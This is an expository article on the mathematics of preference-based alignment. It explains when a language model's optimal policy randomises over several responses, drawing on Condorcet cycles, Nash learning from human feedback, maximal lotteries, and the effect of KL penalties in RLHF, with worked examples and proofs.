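# When an aligned language model should randomise over several distinct responses

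## Policies, pairwise preferences and the preference game

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in answer to a prompt. Developers first train it to continue text from books and websites, and then train it further on human judgements of its answers. This later training is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and prefer. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, but people often disagree about which is better. Training could then push the model towards giving one answer every time, or towards giving several different answers, each some fraction of the time. Which is optimal depends on the training objective and the pattern of disagreement, and can be worked out with mathematics that mostly predates language models.

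### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of the complete response y to a prompt x. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a distribution over all possible responses up to some maximum length. This distribution is the model's policy.

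The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. A pure policy has one response in its support, so it always gives the same answer to the prompt. A mixed policy has two or more. By this definition, almost every language model in ordinary use has a mixed policy, because sampling gives at least a tiny probability to an enormous number of strings. Whether the best policy is mixed depends on what "best" means.

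Users can often reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which should make the policy pure. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial interfaces still return varying answers at that setting. This variation is an engineering issue and doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

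People conflate different kinds of variety in a model's answers. Suppose a town has money for one project, and a user asks whether it should build a library, build a swimming pool or start a bus line. A model with a mixed policy might recommend the library in one conversation and the pool in the next. If it gives each answer as often as some human population does, it also has what *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls distributional pluralism, but a mixed policy doesn't have to match any population's frequencies.

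A model might instead write one response that sets out the case for each of the three projects. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a response that includes every reasonable answer "Overton-pluralistic", after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. A model that always gave this response to the question would have a pure policy, however many views the response included.

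Or the model might recommend the library every time and vary only the wording. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that generated responses tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each paraphrased in many ways. The formal theory treats each wording as a separate response, so this policy counts as mixed even though the user always gets the same advice. Readers therefore learn little from the number of responses in a policy's support unless they know what makes two responses different.

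### Comparing responses in pairs

For a given prompt and two responses y and y', the preference share P(y beats y') is the fraction of people who prefer y. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y' given the prompt. If anyone who is indifferent counts as half a vote for each response, the shares of y over y' and of y' over y add up to 1, and a response has a share of 1/2 against itself.

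Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, more often uses margins. The margin of y over y' is P(y beats y') minus P(y' beats y), which equals 2P(y beats y') − 1. It runs from −1, when everyone prefers y', to 1, when everyone prefers y. If two thirds of people prefer y, the margin is 1/3.

The theory assumes that the shares in the population are known. In practice, developers collect comparisons from a limited number of annotators and extrapolate to everybody else, so the shares used in training are estimates.

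One response beats another when its share is above 1/2, and two distinct responses tie when the share is exactly 1/2. Many of the theorems use a no-tie assumption. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, note that this assumption holds when an odd number of people each rank the responses strictly.

The standard example has three groups of people, each a third of the population, and three responses, which recommend the library (y₁), the pool (y₂) and the bus line (y₃).

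- Group A ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃.
- Group B ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁.
- Group C ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂.

Groups A and C put the library above the pool, so P(y₁ beats y₂) = 2/3. Groups A and B put the pool above the bus line, and groups B and C put the bus line above the library. Each entry below is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | y₁ (library) | y₂ (pool) | y₃ (bus line) |
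|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ (library) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ (pool) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₃ (bus line) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A majority prefers the library to the pool, the pool to the bus line, and the bus line to the library, each time by two to one. This is a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first. Each person has an ordinary ranking from best to worst, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Maura-Rivero and colleagues construct the same pattern with three people ranking three colours.

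A Condorcet winning response beats every other response in a pairwise comparison. There can be at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. The example has none, because the library loses to the bus line, the pool loses to the library, and the bus line loses to the pool. A Condorcet winning response can still exist when other responses form a cycle. If the town had a fourth option that most people preferred to each of these three, it would be the Condorcet winning response, even though the cycle among the three would remain.

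### The preference game

When no response beats all the others, a model cannot follow the instruction "give the answer most people prefer". Whichever project it recommends, there is another that two thirds of the population would prefer. The solution is to compare whole policies rather than single responses.

Imagine two players. Each picks a policy without knowing the other's choice. A referee draws one response from each policy and shows the pair to a randomly chosen person, and the player whose response the person prefers scores a point. If the players pick π and π', the first player's expected score is

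P(π beats π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y beats y'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses y and y'. This is the preference game, in the form that Munos and colleagues give it for language models. The second player is a fiction. Its job is to represent every policy that the developer could have chosen instead.

A Nash policy is one that maximises the score a player can be sure of, whatever the opponent does:

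π* maximises, over all π, the minimum over π' of P(π beats π').

The name comes from the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Game theorists would call a response an action and a policy a strategy. A player could also choose between two policies at random, but Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this adds nothing, because the weighted average of the two policies is itself a policy and gives each response the same probability as the random choice would.

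The guaranteed score turns out to be 1/2 in every preference game, whatever people prefer. The reason is symmetry. Both players have the same responses to choose from, and for any pair of responses the two shares add up to 1. Averaging over the draws preserves this, so

P(π beats π') + P(π' beats π) = 1.

If the players pick the same policy, both terms equal 1/2. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 1/2, since the opponent might pick the same one.

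The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy guarantees a score of at least 1/2. In a game like this with finitely many responses, the highest score the first player can guarantee equals the lowest score to which the second player can hold the first. (A cap on the length of responses makes their number finite, though very large.) The second player can never hold the first below 1/2, because the first player can score 1/2 by copying the second player's policy. The highest score the first player can guarantee is therefore at least 1/2. Since it is also at most 1/2, it is exactly 1/2, which game theorists call the value of the game.

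A Nash policy π* therefore always exists, and we can recognise it because P(π* beats π') is at least 1/2 for every policy π', meaning that no other policy beats it on average. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, but we can speak of a single Nash policy because Liu and colleagues show that if π and π' are in equilibrium, each is also in equilibrium with itself. In an equilibrium each player must score at least 1/2, since otherwise it could do better by copying its opponent. The two scores add up to 1, so each is exactly 1/2, and neither player can push the other below that by changing policy.

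A candidate policy π only needs to be checked against single responses. Its score against a mixed opponent is a weighted average of its scores against single responses, so if it gets at least 1/2 against each response, it gets at least 1/2 against every policy. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, write the same condition in matrix notation as the requirement that pᵀM have no negative entry, where M is the table of margins and p is the list of probabilities.

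Now take the three projects and the policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which recommends each of them a third of the time. Reading down the columns of the table gives its scores:

- against y₁: (1/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/3) = 1/2
- against y₂: (1/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/3) = 1/2
- against y₃: (1/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2

So the uniform mixture is a Nash policy, but none of the pure policies is. Always recommending the library scores only 1/3 against the bus line, always recommending the pool scores 1/3 against the library, and always recommending the bus line scores 1/3 against the pool. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, without ties, a pure policy can be a Nash policy only if its response is a Condorcet winning response.

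The uniform mixture is also the only Nash policy here. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that a policy chooses the library, the pool and the bus line. Every margin between two different projects is 1/3 or −1/3, so the policy's expected margin over the library is (p₃ − p₂)/3. A Nash policy cannot have a negative expected margin over any project, so p₃ ≥ p₂. Similarly, p₁ ≥ p₃ for the pool and p₂ ≥ p₁ for the bus line. Therefore p₁ ≥ p₃ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₁, so all three probabilities are equal.

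The uniform mixture scores 1/2 against every policy, so on average it neither beats nor loses to any of them. But it spreads disappointment more evenly. If the model always recommends the library, group A always gets its first choice and group B always gets its last. Under the mixture, members of each group get their first, second and third choices equally often. Swamy and colleagues make a similar case for randomising: it cannot make everyone happy, but it never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. The mixture's probabilities equal the groups' shares of the population because the example is symmetric; the definition of a Nash policy does not require this.

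A Nash policy can randomise over responses that differ in substance while giving no probability to a worse wording of one of them. Suppose that the library recommendation comes in two wordings, that everyone ranks the two next to each other, and that two thirds of people prefer the clearer one. A policy that gives the clearer wording, the pool and the bus line 1/3 each scores (1/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/3) = 5/9 against the clumsy wording and still scores 1/2 against each of the others, so it is a Nash policy. The same holds whenever a majority prefers one wording, however small the majority. The argument requires everyone to rank the two wordings next to each other, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates that only approximately meet this condition can change the optimal mixture.

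### From voting theory to language models

Voting theorists found this solution while studying elections in which majority preferences form a cycle. In 1965, Kreweras proposed choosing the winner by an optimal lottery, and in 1984 Fishburn independently developed the idea in more detail. Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery. It is the same object as a Nash policy, with candidates in place of responses.

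The early versions differed. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras considered only which candidate won each pairwise contest, not the margin, while Fishburn allowed a family of rules that includes both the win-or-lose version and the one based on margins. The choice between these two versions makes no difference in the library example, because all the majorities are the same size, but it can change the probabilities when majorities are unequal. The preference game uses the margins.

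Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists then repeatedly rediscovered the idea, often under new names. Machine learning researchers know it as the "von Neumann winner", a name Dudík and colleagues used in 2015 in work on algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (June 2023), Wang, Liu and Jin made the von Neumann winner the target for learning from general human preferences. They credit a 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues with pursuing effectively the same goal.

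Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to training large language models in December 2023. The usual method then was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the comparisons to fit a numerical score for each response and then trains the model to score highly. No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, because the library would have to score above the pool, the pool above the bus line and the bus line above the library. Munos and colleagues replaced the scores with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the preference share between them. They then trained the language model towards a Nash policy of the resulting game. They called the method Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and tried it on summarising text.

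In January 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues connected this work back to voting theory, arguing that NLHF and related methods approximate maximal lotteries and so inherit their properties. Halpern and colleagues state that the match is exact for a single prompt with a finite set of candidate responses and no regularisation. In practice, developers regularise NLHF with a KL penalty, a term with weight τ that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The optimum then depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences.

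## Why maximising a reward selects one response, and how a penalty spreads the probability

The numerical score that RLHF fits to each response is its reward, r(y). The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 which assumes that

P(y beats y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))).

The preference model depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. If 51% of people prefer y₁, the gap is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable under this model.

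### Expected reward is linear in the policy

A policy's expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), the average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, and it equals the highest reward only when all the probability is on responses that have it. So if a single response has the highest reward, the only optimal policy is to always give that response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, but so is always giving the same one.

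Moving one percentage point of probability from a lower-reward response to a higher-reward one raises the expected reward by the same amount, however often the model already gives the better response. The expected reward therefore keeps rising until the lower-reward response has no probability left.

A model that maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, the first of which 51% of people prefer. A reward model that captures this perfectly scores the first response slightly higher, so a model that maximises the reward never gives the second, although 49% of people prefer it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this outcome "distribution collapse".

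In the preference game, a player's score is also linear in its policy when the opponent's policy is fixed. A mixture can still be the best policy because the opponent can respond to it. A policy's guaranteed score is its lowest score against any response the opponent could choose, and the minimum of several linear functions can peak at a mixture, such as the uniform one in the library example.

### Which response the reward selects

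When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards can only approximate the preference shares. According to Halpern and colleagues, these rewards rank responses by Borda score in the ideal case, where developers know every preference share and can give each response any reward. A response's Borda score is its average preference share against the responses it is compared with.

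At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can improve the likelihood, so the average share that the model predicts for y must equal its actual average share. The predicted average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher reward.

The response with the highest average is not always the one that beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show this with five labellers and three responses. Two labellers rank them 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. The preference shares, row against column, are:

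| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 | 0.63 |
| Response 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 0.30 |
| Response 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0.57 |

Response 3 beats both others by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winning response. But response 1 has a higher average win rate, because it beats response 2 unanimously. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for response 1, −1.24 for response 2 and 0 for response 3. (Only the differences between rewards matter, so one reward can be set to 0.) These rewards imply that 58% of labellers prefer response 1 to response 3, but only 40% do. A model trained to maximise these rewards always gives response 1, whereas the Nash policy always gives response 3.

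Nobody ranks response 2 first, but its presence decides the outcome. Without it, response 3 would get a higher reward than response 1. There is still a case for response 1, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five rank response 3 last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring this kind of broad acceptability, and note the standard complaint that it rewards blandness.

Actual training data may not produce this result. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that developers usually have only one person judge each pair, so every recorded share is 0 or 1. They prove that reward fitting then gives the highest reward to a response that beats all the others. However, the theorem applies to the recorded judgements, which can differ from the population's preferences. In the example, if a randomly chosen labeller judges responses 1 and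 3, response 1 has a two in five chance of beating every other response in the data.

They also show that response 3 would get the highest reward if several people judged each pair and developers kept only the majority verdict. The rewards would then rank responses by how many others each one beats. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already use majority verdicts.

Maximising the reward selects only the response with the highest reward, unless there is a tie. In the library example, all three projects have an average share of exactly 1/2, so they get equal rewards and every policy is optimal. A small change in the population breaks this tie. If group A grows to 34% and the other two groups shrink to 33% each, the library gets the highest reward and the optimal policy always recommends it. If group B grows instead, the optimal policy always recommends the pool. The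 Nash policy hardly changes when group A grows to 34%, recommending the library, the pool and the bus line with probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Munos and colleagues use a similar population to argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in who is asked.

### Adding the KL penalty

In practice, RLHF subtracts a KL penalty from the expected reward. The objective becomes

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

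where π_ref is the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

To find the optimum, define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference model cancels out and leaves

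τ log Z − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy.

Every response that the reference model can give keeps some probability, because the exponential is never zero. The optimum is therefore mixed whenever the reference model is, but the probabilities may be extremely uneven. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

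π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/τ).

When τ is small, even a small reward gap can make one response far more likely than another. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider a gap of 0.1 at τ = 0.001, a value they describe as common. They calculate that if the reference model gives both responses equally often, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

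With two responses and Bradley–Terry rewards, the exponential factor is (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to a power between 10 and 100. At τ = 0.1, if the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a response that 80% of people prefer gets 99.9999% of the probability.

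### The same penalty in the preference game

Munos and colleagues apply the penalty to both players. The first player's score becomes

P(π beats π') − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π', π_ref),

so each player pays for its own distance from the reference model and gains from its opponent's. They prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. The game without a penalty can have many, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that they need not change smoothly as preferences change. It identifies the penalised solution with what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

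The formula for the optimum follows from the one for RLHF. Suppose the opponent plays the Nash policy π*. The opponent's own penalty is then a constant, and the first player has to maximise

Σ π(y) P(y beats π*) − τ KL(π, π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with the reward r(y) replaced by P(y beats π*), the average share that y gets against the opponent's policy. The best reply is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π*)/τ). In equilibrium the best reply to π* is π* itself, so

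π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π*)/τ).

The policy now appears on both sides, so in general one has to solve for it numerically. With two responses it is easy. Let 51% of people prefer y₁, let the reference model give each response half the time, and let q be the probability of y₁. Then

- P(y₁ beats π*) = 0.50q + 0.51(1 − q)
- P(y₂ beats π*) = 0.49q + 0.50(1 − q)

The difference is 0.01 whatever q is, so q/(1 − q) = exp(0.01/τ). This gives q = 0.525 at τ = 0.1 and q = 0.99995 at τ = 0.001. The table compares the game with RLHF for this case and for a response that 80% prefer, again with a uniform reference.

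| τ | 51% prefer y₁: game | 51%: RLHF | 80% prefer y₁: game | 80%: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 57.4% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 59.9% | 95.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 98.2% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At the same value of τ, the game favours the preferred response less strongly than RLHF does, mostly because the two use different units. The game uses a preference share, which lies between 0 and 1, while RLHF uses a reward gap, which is a logarithm of odds and has no upper limit. Near an even split, the reward gap is about four times as large as the difference in shares, so RLHF needs about four times the penalty to give the same mixture.

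The mixtures in this table come entirely from the penalty. As τ falls towards zero, they approach the pure policy that always gives y₁. In the library example, the mixture comes instead from the pattern of preferences. With a uniform reference model, the policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfies the formula at every value of τ, because each project has a share of exactly 1/2 against that policy.

With other reference models, the penalty can pull the policy a long way from any Nash policy of the original game. Since the penalised Nash policy scores at least 1/2 in its own game, dropping its own penalty from the score shows that

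P(π* beats y) ≥ 1/2 − τ log(1/π_ref(y))

for every response y. For a response that the reference model gives once in a million times, the logarithm is 13.8. At τ = 0.1 the right-hand side is negative and guarantees nothing, and at τ = 0.01 it guarantees a share of only 0.36. A long response can easily be much rarer than one in a million, so a value of τ that seems small may still leave the reference model with a lot of influence.

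### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for training in which minority preferences have almost no influence. They trace it to the reference model and show that it can happen even when the rewards are perfectly accurate. Suppose again that 51% of people prefer y₁, but that the reference model gives y₁ only 1% of the time and y₂ 99%. Under a strong penalty, RLHF nearly eliminates y₁ even though most people prefer it, leaving it with a probability of about 1% at τ = 1 and 1.5% at τ = 0.1. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.0087 makes the two responses equally likely, and at τ = 0.001 the model almost never gives y₂, which 49% of people prefer.

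Reference models are often this lopsided. Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one response was usually far more probable than the other under the reference model. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, because a response's probability is a product with one factor per token and so tends to shrink exponentially as the response gets longer.

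### The preference-matching policy

To avoid this, they propose a different target, the preference-matching policy:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')).

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so if 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₁ gets a probability of 51%. With more responses, each pair keeps the same ratio, but the probabilities are smaller. If a third response is exactly as popular as y₂, then y₁ gets 51/(51 + 49 + 49), or about 34%.

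Maximising the expected value of r(y) − log π(y) gives this optimum. The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is, so the objective is expected reward plus entropy with a weight of 1. Up to a constant, this is the RLHF objective with τ = 1 and a uniform reference model, so the earlier derivation proves that it has this optimum.

Entropy is also essentially the only choice. Suppose we add some function R(π(y)) to the reward of each response. At an optimum, shifting a little probability between responses must not help, which requires r(y) + R(π) + πR'(π) to be the same for every response. Under the preference-matching policy, r(y) is log π(y) plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

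R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two extra terms add only a constant to the expected value, so they don't change the optimum. An ordinary KL penalty does not have this form, because it depends on the reference model.

The pure version of this objective worked badly on real text because the entropy term rewards spreading probability over all possible strings, and far more of these are meaningless than sensible. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is, token by token) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses with a reasonably high probability under the reference model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

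They measured the mismatch between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences on pairs of responses. With the modified objective, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This shows closer agreement with a reward model, not directly with people. The Llama model's output was also less varied by their own measure, with an entropy of 0.79 compared with 1.05 after ordinary RLHF.

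Matching makes sense only where disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion, and Xiao, Li and colleagues ask for it only on prompts that have no single correct answer. If 20% of labellers choose the worse answer by mistake, a matching policy will repeat the mistake 20% of the time. Matching is also not easy to achieve with the preference game. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth transformation of the preference shares makes the game's Nash policy match in general.

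### Whether the penalty narrows the output

Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how the KL penalty affects the diversity of responses. Slocum and colleagues name it as a cause of lost diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward instead and argues that the penalty opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response a positive probability.

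Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the penalised optimum with different things. Without any penalty, the optimum is usually a single response, so the penalty cannot be the original source of the concentration. The penalty keeps the probability of other responses positive, but that probability can be far too small to matter, and at the usual values of τ the optimum is much narrower than the preference-matching policy. In the most careful version of this criticism, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can be broad, but that under common settings it is concentrated on one kind of response, even with perfect training and unlimited data.

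Weak regularisation with unequal rewards is one such setting. Another is training on problems where every correct answer earns the same reward, as is common in mathematics. The reward terms cancel in the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio whatever τ is. If one correct solution is fifteen times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also fifteen times as likely at the optimum.

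Raising τ is an unreliable remedy because it both weakens the effect of the rewards and strengthens the pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a term with weight τ that favours responses likely under the reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(τ/α) exp(r(y)/α). Setting α = τ gives ordinary RLHF, and setting α = 1 with τ close to zero gives approximately the preference-matching policy.

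In their experiments, values of α between these two gave the best results. They suggest that noisy labels are one reason. In the dataset they used, labellers disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. A policy that leans towards the majority helps to filter out such error.

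## The condition for a mixture: no response beats all the others

In the library example the optimum is a mixture because each project loses to another one. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If there are no ties and no KL penalty,

- a pure Nash policy exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winning response, and
- when there is one, always giving it is the only Nash policy.

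So the optimum is a mixture (of at least three responses) exactly when every response loses to some other response.

### The proof

The proof relies on the earlier test for a Nash policy: a score of at least 1/2 against every single response.

Suppose that always giving y* is a Nash policy. Then P(y* beats y) is at least 1/2 for every y. Since there are no ties, it is above 1/2 for every y other than y*, so y* is a Condorcet winning response.

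Suppose instead that y* is a Condorcet winner. It has a share of 1/2 against itself and more than 1/2 against every other response, so a model that always gives y* passes the test.

It remains to rule out other Nash policies. Let π be a policy that gives y* with some probability q below 1. Then

P(y* beats π) = q/2 + Σ π(y) P(y* beats y) > q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2,

where the sum runs over the responses other than y*. So π scores less than 1/2 against y* and fails the test.

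The proof holds for majorities of any size, so if 51% of people prefer one response to each alternative, the only Nash policy is to give that response every time. The preference game alone therefore doesn't protect a minority of 49%. But the incentive to drop the last alternatives can be very weak. A policy that gives the winning response 90% of the time, and otherwise gives responses that lose to it by 51 to 49, scores 0.499 against the winning response. A training run could easily stop short of the exact optimum that the theorem describes.

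### Generalised rock-paper-scissors

Economists had already found the same condition for a wider class of games. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call a game a generalised rock-paper-scissors matrix if every column of its payoff table contains a positive number. In a table of margins, a positive number in y's column means that some response beats y, so in a game of this kind every response loses to another. They show that a game has a pure equilibrium if and only if it is not of this kind.

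Their result requires only a response that no other response beats, even if it ties with some, so it does not need the no-tie assumption. Without ties, such a response is the same as a Condorcet winning response, and Liu and colleagues add that the Nash policy is then unique. Ties can allow more than one Nash policy. For example, if people split evenly between two responses that both beat all the rest, then either response, or any mixture of the two, is optimal.

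Duersch and colleagues also give a condition that makes a mixture unnecessary. Some response is unbeaten if we can order the responses, perhaps from shortest to longest, so that the share against any fixed rival rises to a single peak and then falls along that order.

To find an unbeaten response, go along the line from the left until you reach the first response, b, that loses to some response a on its left. If there is no such b, the last response on the line is unbeaten. Otherwise, let c be the response just before b. Nothing to the left of c beats it, because b is the first response to lose in that way. Now take any response d from b onwards. The share against a is 1/2 at a and lower at b, so it has passed its peak by b and is still below 1/2 at d. Therefore a beats d. If c is a, then d does not beat c. If not, c lies between a and d. The share against d is above 1/2 at a and exactly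 1/2 at d, and a curve with one peak cannot fall below both of these values in between. So d does not beat c in this case either, and c is unbeaten.

This could describe a prompt where people disagree only about how much detail they want, but not the three projects, which cannot be ordered this way.

### Majority cycles with a winner

If no response beats all the others, there must be a majority cycle. From any response, we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Because there are finitely many responses, we eventually return to one we have already visited, and the responses on that loop form a cycle.

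The converse is false: a cycle does not guarantee a mixture. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with four responses, whose preference shares, row against column, are:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. But response 4 beats all three, so the only Nash policy is to give response 4 every time. Duersch and colleagues make the same point by adding to rock-paper-scissors a fourth move that beats the other three.

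If response 4 were not available, the Nash policy would choose the other three with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. This mixture scores 1/2 against each of them, but only 0.48 against response 4. Adding a response can therefore turn a mixed optimum into a pure one, even when preferences among the existing responses stay the same.

Suppose someone in the town from the earlier example proposes a park, and everyone ranks it second. Only group A, whose favourite is the library, prefers the library to the park, so the park beats the library by two to one. It beats the pool and the bus line by the same margin. The optimal policy changes from recommending each of the three projects a third of the time to always recommending the park. A Condorcet winning response can therefore be a compromise that nobody ranks first.

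We can look for a Condorcet winning response without comparing every pair. We compare two responses, discard the loser, compare the winner with a third, and continue until one is left. A response that has lost once cannot beat all the others, so only the survivor can be the Condorcet winning response. We then compare it with the responses it has not yet been compared with. With n responses, this takes fewer than 2n comparisons. But a language model can produce far too many responses to test them all, so developers can only establish that a response beats the ones they have tested. Finding a cycle among a few sampled responses does not show that the optimum is a mixture, because a response outside the sample might beat them all.

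### What RLHF and NLHF select

A majority cycle can be a problem for RLHF even when the Nash policy is pure, because RLHF needs a numerical reward. Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures people's preferences if r(y) is greater than r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. This is a weak requirement, since the rewards only have to match the direction of each majority, not its size. They prove that, without ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

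The library example showed why a cycle rules out such a reward. If there is no cycle, then by the argument above some response beats all the others. We give it the highest reward and set it aside. The remaining responses have no cycle either, so one of them beats the rest and gets the next highest reward. Repeating this gives every response a reward.

Liu and colleagues combine the two conditions to compare RLHF and NLHF. The table applies when there is no KL penalty, training reaches the optimum, and no two responses share the highest reward.

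| Preferences | RLHF always gives | NLHF gives |
|---|---|---|
| The shares fit the Bradley–Terry model | the Condorcet winning response | the Condorcet winning response |
| The shares do not fit the model, but there is no cycle | one response, possibly a different one | the Condorcet winning response |
| There is a cycle and a Condorcet winning response | one response, possibly a different one | the Condorcet winning response |
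| There is a cycle and no Condorcet winning response | one response | a mixture |

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the response with the highest reward beats every other, because a response wins more than half of its comparisons with any lower-reward response. It also has a higher win rate against each possible rival than any alternative does, so it is the best reply whatever the opponent does. RLHF and NLHF then have the same optimum.

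The two methods disagree in the previous section's example of five labellers, which has no cycle. The four-response matrix above shows how they can also disagree when there is a cycle. Response 4 has the highest average share in that matrix, 0.515, so RLHF also selects it. But if 60% of people preferred response 3 to response 1, instead of 54%, the average for response 3 would rise from 0.505 to 0.52. RLHF would then always give response 3, although response 4 would still beat every other response.

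The rewards should tie in a perfectly symmetric cycle, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect the randomness of training to give one response a slightly higher reward, which would bias the model towards it for no good reason.

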